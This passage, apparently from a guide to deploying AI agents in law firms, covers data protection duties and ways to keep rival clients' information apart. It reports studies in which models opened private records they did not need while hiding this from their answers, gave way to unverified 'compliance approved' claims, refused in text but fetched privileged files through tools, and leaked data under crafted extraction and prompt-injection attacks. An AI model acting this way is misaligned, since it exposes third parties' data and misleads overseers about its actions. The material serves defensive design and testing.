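Data protection law covers the personal details in a deal file, even if the person they describe is nobody's client. Most of these details would never affect a share price, so the rules on inside information don't cover them. Suppose the target company sues A to stop the bid, and a former accountant at the target agrees to give evidence for A. She gives A's lawyers her private phone number and mentions that she left the company because of depression. The agent saves a note about her. A month later, B's team asks who could explain the target's accounts, and the agent suggests the accountant, with her number and a warning that she has been unwell.

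A can complain that the firm broke its confidence. The accountant has a separate complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU, or under the UK GDPR, the version the UK kept when it left the EU and has since amended. Her complaint depends on who was responsible for her data, why they used it and on what legal basis, how much of it they needed, how long they could keep it and how the use affected her.

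### What regulators have published on agents

The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, published its report on agents in January 2026. Its central chapter is *Data protection and privacy risks*. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the report is expressly not guidance. The ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than the report because the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

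The ICO has not yet published its AI code. Regulations requiring the ICO to prepare it came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). On 29 May the ICO promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27. It then ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November, which Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes as a non-binding account of how the ICO currently reads the law. The call included 30 requests for evidence, one of them about keeping users' sessions apart, according to Rijo's follow-up, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its work on agents and the code as forthcoming.

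Existing law already applies, so a UK firm can't use the delay as a defence. ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" when the ICO opened the call for evidence (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives more detail in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide to applying the EU GDPR to agents. The guide doesn't bind regulators in other countries. France's regulator, the CNIL, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, have older guidance on outside providers that also helps with agents.

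### Who is the controller?

The AEPD recommends working out each company's role by imagining that people did the agent's work. If an agent books an employee's business trip, the analysis is the same as if an office assistant or an outside travel agency had booked it.

The law firm is a controller. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors give the example of a law firm that a company hires for a dispute. The company doesn't normally tell the firm which personal data to use or how, so the firm decides. The firm is still a controller when it hands the work to an agent, because it chose the agent and gave it the task. A is also a controller, for the data in its own files.

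The company that sells the agent is a processor as long as it follows the firm's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that limits the seller to those instructions, binds its staff to confidentiality and makes it delete or return the data when the service ends. If the seller buys the model from another company, that company becomes a sub-processor, and the seller needs the firm's authorisation to use it. Even if the firm has given a general authorisation for sub-processors, the seller must tell the firm before adding or replacing one, in time for the firm to object. A seller that routes some requests to a second company's model without telling the firm would break this rule.

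Tools are harder to classify because their role depends on what the agent sends them and why. The table applies the AEPD's distinctions to A's lawsuit.

| Company | What it does | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Decides to use the accountant's details in A's defence | Controller |
| Agent vendor | Runs the agent on the firm's instructions | Processor |
| Model provider | Processes text for the vendor, or for the firm under a direct contract | Sub-processor or processor |
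| Translation tool | Translates the accountant's statement for the firm | Processor |
| Public register | Supplies details of the target's directors under its own legal duties | Separate controller |
| Share-price service | Receives no personal data and can't link the request to a user | None |

An agent may choose a tool halfway through a task, before anyone has worked out the tool's role. The AEPD therefore expects the controller to document where data go and suggests keeping a list of approved services. It also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or give consent on a user's behalf to read a news article. The user would then have a relationship with a company they had never heard of. If a tool or provider handles the data outside the EU or the UK, the firm must also meet the rules on international transfers.

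A contract that calls a supplier a "processor" doesn't prove that it is one. In *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO wants organisations to have evidence of a supplier's purposes and controls, "rather than relying on labels or contract-based assurances alone". The paper is about advertising, but a law firm has at least as much reason to check its suppliers.

### When a provider reuses the data

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides why and how to use personal data counts as a controller for that use. The provider remains a processor if it opens the accountant's note to fix a fault the firm reported, but becomes a controller if it uses the note to train a model for other customers, because improving its product is its own purpose.

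The provider's role is less clear when it keeps prompts for safety checks, as some providers do for 30 days to look for misuse of their models. A provider could argue that this is part of a secure service and that the firm agreed to it. But if the provider sets the period, decides what to look for and won't let the firm refuse, it looks more like a controller for those copies. The firm should ask which role the provider accepts, since that determines who must deal with a request from the accountant.

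A provider that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis and owes its own duties to the people whose data it uses. The firm also needs a lawful ground for letting the provider reuse the data. In guidance from 2022, the CNIL said that a processor may reuse data for itself only with the controller's written permission. The controller must first check that each new purpose is compatible with the original one, so it can't give blanket permission in advance. A law firm would struggle to show that model training is compatible. A witness in a takeover dispute is unlikely to expect their evidence to be used to improve a commercial product, and the firm's duty of confidentiality may also forbid the reuse.

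Training is also hard to undo. The EDPB concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Some of the accountant's details might therefore remain in the model after the firm and the provider had both deleted the note.

### Why "general assistance" is too broad a purpose

The GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents. A firm that buys a general-purpose agent could create this risk by recording the purpose as "general assistance to staff".

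The other rules depend on the purpose, and "general assistance" is too broad for a firm to apply them. The firm can't say which data are necessary, because almost any document might help someone eventually. It also can't say when to delete them, because staff will always need assistance. No later use would be incompatible, so the agent could give the accountant's number to B's team without going beyond the stated purpose. The accountant would also learn nothing useful from a privacy notice that gave "general assistance" as the purpose.

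The AEPD says that an agent "is not a purpose in itself" but a means that can serve several different purposes. The firm should therefore define each purpose by the work the agent is used for. For example, the firm uses the accountant's details to defend A against the target's claim, and it uses the agent's logs to keep the system secure and investigate faults. Using material from A's case to improve the agent is a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

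Giving the accountant's details to B's team also uses them for a new purpose, which is clearly incompatible with the first. To judge compatibility, the firm has to consider the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the likely consequences for her and any safeguards. Both matters concern the same target, but she spoke to A's lawyers because she had agreed to be A's witness. Information about her health is particularly sensitive. She might get an unexpected call from a rival bidder, and her former employer might find out that she is helping its opponent.

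Other cases will be harder to decide. According to Rijo, one of the ICO's 30 requests is for real examples of compatibility assessments for new purposes, which suggests that the regulator has not seen many good ones. For customer service, the AEPD tells controllers to consider whether an agent needs past customers' personal data in its memory. A law firm's agent could keep the general lesson that former finance staff are often good witnesses on company accounts, without naming anyone. Removing the name may satisfy data protection law but still leave a confidentiality problem, as with the earlier note that bidders would probably stop near $42.

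### Finding a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis from the list in Article 6. For A's defence, the firm would normally rely on legitimate interests. The firm has to identify the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the accountant's own interests don't outweigh it. According to the AEPD, a controller that replaces a clerk with an agent needs no new basis if the agent uses the same data and services. If the agent also starts compiling profiles of every witness the firm has met, the firm needs a basis for the profiles.

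The remark about depression must pass a second test, because the GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that a party needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It may cover A's lawyers, who have to know whether their witness can face questioning in court. Even if B has a legitimate interest in the target's accounts, the exception doesn't cover B's team, because B wants to value a company and has no claim to bring or defend.

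An agent can also infer health data that nobody gave it. It might record that a witness is ill because of three cancelled calls and a reference to a hospital. The ICO expects organisations to assess in advance whether their agents could make such inferences, and either to have a lawful ground for them or to use technical measures to restrict them.

A's consent to the firm's use of AI can't replace any of this, because it covers only A's own information.

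### How much may the agent read?

The GDPR limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could ask the organiser about that one name instead of downloading the whole list. It can apply the same limit to each step of a task. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to correct the spelling in an email, and it doesn't need to analyse the text to send the email.

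The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much to limit an agent's access to data. Some wanted users to choose at the start which data an agent could open for each purpose, perhaps adding more as it proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO accepts that limits may make agents less capable, but it says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". For a law firm, that rules out connecting the agent to every closed file, and the personal information in those files, on the chance that one contains a good precedent.

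A medical experiment suggests that agents won't reliably limit themselves to the personal data they need. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical questions that they could answer without knowing who the patient was, along with access to invented records containing names and other identifiers. Across four levels of restriction in the instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the identifying records in 11.3 to 38.3% of trials. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials at the loosest level but in none at the two strictest, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

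In 5.6 to 14.7% of trials, the first three models opened the records but left no marker in the answer. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought these models had respected the limit. Under the GDPR, retrieving the data already counts as processing, so the firm can break the rule even if the agent never repeats the data.

Pressure from the user caused much of the unnecessary access. With restrictions in place, these three models opened the records in 0.3 to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, but in 43 to 76% when the user claimed without proof that the workflow had approval. A lawyer on B's team who types "compliance has cleared this" might have a similar effect on a firm's agent, though nobody has shown this for legal files.

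Opening the records did not clearly improve the answers, but this is only mild evidence against wide access because Lee and colleagues had chosen questions that didn't require identifiers. They also tested a check on each request before the agent could open a record. For DeepSeek V4 Pro under the strictest instructions, the check cut the rate of hidden access from 3.72% to almost zero. The check's instructions specified which kinds of task needed identifiers, and a firm can't always define these as clearly. If another company's model does the checking, the firm also has one more processor to account for.

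### Deleting data that other rules say to keep

A firm may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose it holds them for requires. It probably needs the accountant's statement until A's lawsuit ends, and for some years afterward in case A sues the firm over its advice. The agent's note about her is useful for a much shorter time. The AEPD recommends separate retention periods for each part of the system, because a single period would tend to match the longest one any part needs.

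The right to erasure does not override financial firms' legal duties to keep certain records. EU and UK rules require investment firms to keep certain calls and messages about trades for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. UK money laundering rules require firms to keep their identity checks for five years after a client relationship ends and then, with some exceptions, to delete the personal data in them. The right to erasure also does not apply when a firm needs the data for legal claims.

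The conflict between keeping records and deleting personal data is usually smaller than it first appears, because the duty to keep a record doesn't extend to every copy of it. A bank that must keep a trader's message can still delete the agent's summary of it, unless the rules also cover the summary. The bank can also stop the agent from searching the archived message. Keeping the message for the regulator doesn't justify using it for new work.

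The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, and the UK version covers only those under UK law. A London firm under a US order to preserve evidence would therefore have to rely on the exception for legal claims and show why it needs each category of data.

The accountant may discover what happened and ask the firm to erase everything about her, but the log is the best evidence that the agent passed on her details. The firm should delete the note from the agent's memory so nobody can use it again. It can keep the log entry and limit access to the investigators, because both she and the firm may need the entry in a legal claim. The leak may be a personal data breach that the firm has to report within a short deadline.

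### Professional secrecy against the right to know

People have a right to know who uses their data and to get a copy of it. A controller that obtains the data from someone else must normally tell the person within a month. But if a bidder sends its lawyers a list of the target company's managers with comments on each, telling the managers would reveal the bid.

Article 14 of the EU GDPR makes an exception to the duty to inform people about the use of their data when the data must stay confidential under a duty of professional secrecy in EU or national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 goes further and exempts legally privileged information, and information that a legal adviser must keep confidential for a client, from both the duty to inform and the right of access. UK law gives banks a narrower exemption for corporate finance work if disclosure could affect the price of a security.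 In both systems, one person's right to a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others.

These exceptions don't justify withholding information about the agent itself. According to the AEPD, a controller must tell people if using an agent adds recipients of their data or changes how long the controller keeps it. When the accountant gives her statement, the firm can tell her that an AI provider processes its documents without revealing anything about A's strategy.

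Confidentiality can also prevent the accountant from finding out about the firm's mistakes. If she asks the firm for its records about her, it can lawfully withhold the agent's note because it owes A confidentiality. She then has no way of learning that B's team has seen it. The exemption removes the firm's duty to tell her, but the firm must still limit access to the data and keep them secure. Since she can't check this herself, somebody inside the firm has to. The data protection officer is the obvious choice because the job includes monitoring compliance, provided that the officer works for neither bidder and may look at both files.

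Answering an access request can carry information across a barrier. Suppose client A's finance director asks the firm for everything it holds about him. Client B's file may contain the agent's assessment of how far he can push his board. The firm has to search B's file to answer properly, but A's team must not see the results, and the reply should not give any sign that B's lawyers have been studying him. Someone outside both teams should search each matter separately, and in separate sessions if they use the agent.

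The firm's own staff can make access requests too. The AEPD says the prompts people have typed may fall within their right of access. A lawyer who leaves the firm after a dispute could ask for two years of prompts, many of them quoting client papers. The firm would have to remove the clients' confidential information before handing over the prompts.

### Automated decisions on credit and advice

Suppose D, the lender, also lends to self-employed people and uses its own agent to screen their applications. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit can easily have such effects. D may fully automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant must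 generally be able to contest the result and have a human intervene.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Firms may now automate most decisions the article covered if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use health or other sensitive data. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026).

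Having an employee click "approve" isn't enough to take D outside these rules. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency made an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders drew on strongly. By the same reasoning, an agent's summary that calls an applicant "high risk" could itself count as the decision if loan officers almost always follow it. The AEPD looks at whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training and information to judge it, and freedom from pressure to agree. To check its own review process, D could begin by counting how often its loan officers overrule the agent.

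A shared memory makes such a decision very hard to explain. Under the ICO's draft guidance, quoted by Slaughter and May (2026), applicants should get "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" and not a copy of the privacy notice. Suppose D's agent refuses a loan partly because its memory contains information from a confidential deal that the applicant's largest customer is about to close. D could not give the true reason without revealing the deal, and an explanation that left it out would be misleading. D therefore has to block the agent's access to information about the deal before the agent makes the decision.

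Advice must be classified more carefully. An agent that recommends an investment fund usually isn't making a decision about the customer if the customer is free to ignore the recommendation, but it probably is making one if it finds the customer unsuitable and closes the application. A law firm could face the same question with an intake agent. If the agent turns away a person whose asylum appeal is due in two days, and no lawyer looks at the case, the effect on that person may be greater than that of a bank refusing a loan.

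## Building separation between clients into the agent

A firm can more easily meet its duties of confidentiality, market conduct and data protection if its agent can't open client A's file while working for client B. But a lawyer who acts for both A and client D has good reason to use the agent on both matters, so the firm doesn't have to keep every file separate. It needs a rule for which files one agent may read together and where the agent may write after reading them.

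### The Chinese Wall model

Brewer and Nash (1989) wrote such a rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* for analysts at financial firms who advise competing companies. Their model sorts information at three levels. Each file about a company is an object, and all the objects about that company form its company dataset. The datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. In the example, bidders A, B and C form one class, and lender D is alone in another.

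The model applies to "subjects", meaning people and the programs that act for them. For an agent, the subject is an agent identity, an account with its own permissions and record of what it has read. The system keeps these records in a table called N, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry N(u, c) is true if subject u has ever had access to object c. Every entry starts as false.

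Write x(c) for the class of object c and y(c) for its company dataset. Under the read rule, subject u may open object r only if every object c that it has already opened satisfies

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

The agent may read a new file only if every file it has already read either concerns the same company or belongs to a different class. The first request always succeeds because there is no history to check. A new identity can therefore start with A, B or C, but is then permanently barred from the other two.

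The read rule alone does not stop information from passing indirectly. Suppose one identity reads A and D, then saves A's $42 ceiling in D's file. A second identity that has read B may also read D, and finds the $42 there. The write rule prevents this by letting an identity write to a company's dataset only if it may read that dataset and has not had access to any other company's confidential objects.

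The table follows one agent identity through seven requests.

| Step | Request | Client files already read | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read A | None | Allowed | There is no history |
| 2 | Write to A | A | Allowed | The agent has read no other client's file |
| 3 | Read B | A | Refused | B competes with A |
| 4 | Read D | A | Allowed | D belongs to another class |
| 5 | Write to D | A and D | Refused | A's information could enter D's file |
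| 6 | Write to A | A and D | Refused | D's information could enter A's file |
| 7 | Read C | A and D | Refused | C competes with A |

By reading D at step 4, the agent loses the permission to write to A that it had at step 2.

The firm needs at least three identities to read all four clients' files, because no identity may read two bidders' files. One of the three can also read D's. If the agents must also write to every file, the firm needs four identities, because an identity can write to a client's file only while it has read no other client's. The table permanently records what each identity has read, so no identity can ever write for two clients.

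Under this restriction, a consultant who advises a bank and an oil company could read both files but write in neither. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, called this unacceptable in practice and traced it to the decision to treat a person and that person's programs as one subject. Brewer and Nash made that decision because otherwise someone could read two rivals' files by opening each in a different program.

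Sandhu's solution is to keep one record for each person, which limits the companies they may read about, and another for each program they run, which limits it to a fixed set of companies, normally one. A lawyer who acts for A and D can then write to both files by using a separate agent session for each, but none of that lawyer's sessions can open B's or C's file. A firm that tracked only the agents would miss a lawyer who used one agent for A and another for B.

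The write rule also suits programs better than people because it protects an honest user from hostile code hidden in their software. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is a similar danger. By contrast, as Sandhu points out, no computer system can stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a competitor.

Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the original write rule too restrictive, but proposed letting the conflicts themselves change. In the example, an agent that had read A might be allowed to write to D's file, and the system would then close D's file to anyone who had read B or C. This keeps the agent useful for longer, but D's own lawyers might lose access to their client's file because of a colleague's note.

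### Where the model fits agents badly

Brewer and Nash put each company in exactly one conflict class, which doesn't always match real conflicts. Suppose D agrees to finance B's bid. D must then share information with B but conflicts with A and C. If the firm adds D to the bidders' class, no agent can read both B and D, and if it leaves D out, an agent can read both A and D. A list of conflicting pairs would solve this. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter that reports a major flaw in the original proof, also treats conflict as a relation between pairs.

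The free first choice also makes little sense for an agent. If B's lawyer asked for a pricing memo and C's file ranked highest in the search, the agent would open C's file and lock itself out of B's. The firm should specify which client the agent is working for before its first search.

**Sanitised information.** The model lets everyone read information that the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash assume this is possible, but note that it takes enough data to hide the source. Three bidders are too few, because B knows its own limit and can work out that a shared note that "one bidder will stop near $42" refers to A or C.

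Under the model, anyone may read public information, but a web search also sends out a query, which counts as writing and may contain A's ceiling. Applied strictly, the write rule would forbid all web searches by an agent that had read a client's file. The firm could instead give web searches to a second agent that has read no client files and works only from a question the lawyer has typed and checked.

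Conflicts staff, the firm's general counsel and an investigator after a leak may need to compare A's file with B's. The model doesn't let any subject do this, so a firm has to make an exception for a few named people who work for none of the bidders. Like a bank's compliance staff, they need their own agent, which should not save anything where the client teams' agents can find it.

The read rule stops A's aims from influencing B's advice through the agent's reading, because the identity that advises B has never read A's file. But it allows one identity to read both A's and D's files. An agent that has read D's loan terms might steer A towards borrowing from D without quoting them, much as the small model in the interference experiment sometimes followed the wrong client's aims. The write rule prevents this only if the firm counts showing an answer on a lawyer's screen as writing to that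 client's file. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between queries, similarly checks each item before displaying it, under the same kind of rule as for data sent to a tool.

### Instructions in the prompt alone

The easiest way to separate clients is to tell the agent never to use one client's information for another. This works only if the model gives that instruction priority over everything else it reads.

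Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how 14 open-weight models handle conflicting instructions. In one experiment, each instruction carried a priority number, and the models had to follow the one with the lowest number. For every model, the results ruled out a success rate of 95% or more on usable replies, even with only two priority levels. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the priority rule in 98.51% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in only 87.08% of all usable replies, because it sometimes followed neither. Following neither might be harmless where the danger is disclosure, so the higher figure may be the fairer one for a law firm. Even by that measure, the model obeyed the wrong instruction about 1.5% of the time.

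When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they also rarely mentioned the conflict. At most 2.92% of these replies flagged or hedged the problem, so a lawyer would seldom learn that the agent had dropped the firm's rule. The instructions were about things like file locations and output formats, not confidential information. Laddha and colleagues also did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

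*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares giving agents instructions with having separate software enforce the rules. In one test, which involved no attacker, five GPT-4.1 agents answered questions about drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. With instructions alone, they made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With enforcement, no unapproved request got through, and the agents still answered all 15 questions correctly.

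Longer instructions may not help. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that hold somebody's private information while an outsider tries to extract it. One existing defence was a detailed prompt that told the agent to check the outsider's identity and the owner's consent. It let through 1.9 to 3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks it was designed for, but 43.8 to 75.6% under three new ones that made disclosure look like ordinary work. A simpler version of the prompt leaked less under all three. In the most successful attack, the agent revealed which records were true by what it chose to delete, without writing any of the information.

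### Rules enforced outside the model

FORGE, the software that Palumbo and colleagues built, monitors an agent from outside. It records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the agent tries to act, FORGE pauses the action and checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A law firm could write a rule that blocks any email to B that depends on something from A's file. Because the links form chains, the rule would still apply if the agent had summarised that material in a note and then drafted the email from the note.

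Nothing the model writes can override such a rule. But this guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant dependency. FORGE will also enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one.

Palumbo and colleagues also show how to split a shared agent. They started with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people through different messaging channels while keeping one shared memory. They replaced it with four agents, one each for the owner's private affairs, the owner's manager, a project team and an outside client. Each has its own files, transcripts and search index. The rules allow four of the 12 possible routes by which one agent could query another. The manager's agent and the project agent may query the private agent, and the client's agent and the private agent may query the project agent.

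In the demonstration, the manager's agent asks when the owner, Alex, is free. The private agent's first draft mentions medical appointments, a family dinner and stress about a client. A second model detects that the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, and FORGE blocks it. The private agent then rewrites the draft without access to the original records, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The manager receives only the times. A stricter rule covers the outside client, who gets no project data until a vice-president approves its release.

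This is a worked example, and Palumbo and colleagues did not measure how often the split agents leak. They acknowledge that the second model could miss a private detail. The permitted routes also form a chain from the private agent through the project agent to the client, so the rules have to block private information at each step. A law firm with separate agents for A, B, C and D would have the same 12 routes and should normally allow none of them.

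FLOWSEAL, a system built by Shim and colleagues, similarly intercepts each outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't authorised to receive them, a separate model compares the message with the records. Across all their tests, FLOWSEAL leaked 0 to 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. It still relies on the separate model's judgment, and the tests excluded prompt injection.

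This kind of check is less suitable when rival clients share an agent. If the system withholds any memo that reveals A's ceiling, B's lawyer could ask for memos that mention $41, $42 and $43 and see which one is withheld. An agent that has never had access to A's file can't reveal the ceiling this way.

### Labels that travel with information

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything the agent makes from it. In *APPA* (2026), a label includes the set of people who may read the data, and combining data can only shrink that set. Suppose A's team and one partner may read A's email, while D's team and the same partner may read D's loan agreement. Only the partner may read a summary that draws on both. If the agent combined A's papers with B's and the two teams had no member in common, nobody on either team could read the result.

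Strict labels tend to spread until they block ordinary work, a problem called label creep. An agent that reads A's ceiling while checking a date may then be unable to send even a lunch invitation to anyone outside A's team.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without a language model. Most of their experiments ran 1,000 invented tasks, each with 20 tool calls, through groups of agents connected in different ways. The researchers measured the share of calls that either brought in sensitive information or came after the agent had seen some, since a strict system might block those calls.

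Using more agents reduced this share, because each agent saw less, and so did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement left some label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to relax labels. For example, a partner at a law firm might remove the restriction from A's offer price once A has announced its bid.

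Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a set of office and personal tasks in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. All three set-ups in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
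| Strict information-flow labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE rules for individual actions | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The strict labels stopped almost all the attacks but also most of the ordinary work. FORGE's own rules did better because they can allow an action the user requested even after the agent has read untrusted text. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because it gave the agents the reason for each blocked action and let them correct it.

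FORGE checked the agent's tool calls on AgentDojo but not its final written answers, so attacks that needed only a written answer could still succeed. This would be a serious gap for a law firm, because B's memo is a written answer.

A more precise method keeps a label only when the labelled information flows into the agent's next action. On AgentDojo, *Sightline* (2026) used this method to remove more label creep than seven other methods, significantly more than six of them, and let no attack through. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these defences, warns that an agent's unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content. If A's ceiling shaped the advice without appearing in it, a method that looks for flows could drop A's label by mistake. When clients are rivals, it is safer to keep their papers in separate sessions.

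### Choosing a design

A search that checks permissions at retrieval returns only passages cleared for both the lawyer and the current matter. Labelling the files correctly is the difficult part. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which uses an invented medical clinic as its example, a model labels each document once and fixed software then decides every request. This makes the decisions consistent, but a wrong label exposes the document every time someone searches for it. Labelling is easier for law firms because most of their documents already carry a matter number. They can keep unfiled emails out of the index until a person assigns them to a matter.

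Splitting memory by client stops the agent's notes from passing between clients, but it doesn't separate the search index or tool accounts. It also prevents the agent from reusing harmless lessons across clients, such as the format a particular court prefers. A lawyer could write them in a shared guide.

| Design | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent for each matter, with its own index, notes and logins | Crossings through search, memory and shared sessions | Misfiled documents; lawyers who work on both sides | Set-up and testing for every matter |
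| Permissions checked at retrieval | Searches that return another client's file | Saved notes, shared sessions and wrong permissions | Accurate permissions on every document |
| Memory split by client | Notes that pass from one client's work to another's | The search index, tool accounts and logs | The agent can't reuse general lessons |
| Information-flow labels | Indirect routes through notes and summaries | Wrong labels; outputs that the software doesn't check | Blocked work and a process for relaxing labels |
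| Instructions in the prompt alone | Some ordinary mistakes | Anything the model misreads, ignores or fails to recognise | Almost nothing to set up |

A firm should use separate agents for rival clients and also check permissions at retrieval, so that the agents don't all have the same access. Brewer and Nash's write rule leads to much the same design, since each client's file needs its own writer. Separating by matter is stricter than separating by client and also helps with data protection, because an agent that handles a client's office lease has no need to read about the health of a witness in the same client's lawsuit.

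Giving each matter its own agent need not be expensive, even for a firm with 5,000 matters, because the agents can all use the same model. The firm's software can create the accounts, indexes and notes automatically when it opens a matter. Most of the continuing cost comes from keeping permissions correct as people join and leave teams.

Labels are most useful where information has to move, for example when D finances A's bid and both clients agree to share some papers. Instructions are worth including because they take little effort to write, but a firm shouldn't count them as an information barrier.

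### A test with planted facts

A firm can test the separation by extending the dummy-file check on its retrieval index to the whole agent. It should create two test matters for fictional rivals, plant invented facts in one, and try to get the agent to reveal them while working on the other. The clients should be fictional because invented facts planted in a real client's file could end up in that client's advice. The test should use the same agent, settings and software as real client work.

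The first test matter needs a different marker in each place where information might cross, such as a document, a saved note, an email account and a log, so that the firm can tell which route a leaked marker took. Some markers should be random strings, which software can find easily, and others should be realistic facts that an agent might paraphrase, such as a ceiling of $61.37 or the name of an invented bank. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) uses software that scans each request to the model for a planted string just before sending it, to keep the answers to an agent test out of the agent's prompts. A firm could scan outgoing messages in the same way.

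Before testing for leaks, someone should ask the first team's agent for each marker it ought to find. If it can't find them, the search may be broken, and the other team's agent failing to find them wouldn't show that the two teams' information is separate.

The tester then works as a member of the rival team. The queries should include routine tasks, such as a pricing memo, as well as direct questions about the rival, claims that compliance has approved access, and follow-up questions. In a case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, opened a file marked as protected while checking the status of a clinical trial. Its main answer didn't mention what the file contained, but it revealed the information when asked a follow-up question.

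The tester also has to read the tool logs. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a legal example in which a model refused a request in its reply but retrieved privileged case files through a tool call. If agents are supposed to be separate, the separation has failed when one retrieves a marker from the other side, even if its answer never mentions the marker.

Hints can also leak client information. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, grades a financial adviser's replies as clear breaches, partial deviations or full adherence. Confirming to an outsider that someone is a client is a clear breach, while a vague reference to another client's affairs is a partial deviation. Li and Shi use a stricter standard in one of their cases, counting any signal that narrows down a secret witness's department or role as a leak. The stricter standard suits rival bidders,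 because "expect competition above $60" could be almost as useful to B as the exact figure.

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials with no leak | Leak rate below, at 95% confidence | Claim the result supports |
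|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | The test found no gross fault |
| 59 | 5% | Fewer than 1 in 20 such queries leak |
| 300 | 1% | Fewer than 1 in 100 such queries leak |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such queries leak |

Even a 1% leak rate may be too high, because an agent that handled 200 similar queries a day would leak about twice a day. No number of clean trials can show that a leak is impossible. To show that, the firm needs evidence from the permissions that B's agent has no way to reach A's file.

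The trials must also be independent. If a tester asks 30 different questions ten times each, and the agent responds the same way to every repetition, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Varying the wording, the task and the user's role makes the trials more independent, and starting a new session each time prevents one answer from affecting the next. The result applies only to the kinds of query tested and to the system as tested, so the firm should repeat the test after it changes the model, the permissions or the connected tools.

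One leak in 300 trials raises the limit only to about 1.6%. But if the permissions were supposed to make the file unreachable, even one leak means they don't, and the firm should find the cause before it uses the agent on real matters.

The firm can test for influence, which a search for markers won't detect, by changing the planted fact and seeing whether the advice changes. It could ask the rival team's agent for a recommended bid 150 times with a ceiling of $38 planted in the first matter and 150 times with a ceiling of $61, keeping everything else the same. If the average recommendation rises with the ceiling by more than chance would explain, information is crossing even though no answer quotes it. If the average doesn't move, ordinary variation between the agent's answers could still be hiding a small influence.

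## Letting an agent read documents from outsiders

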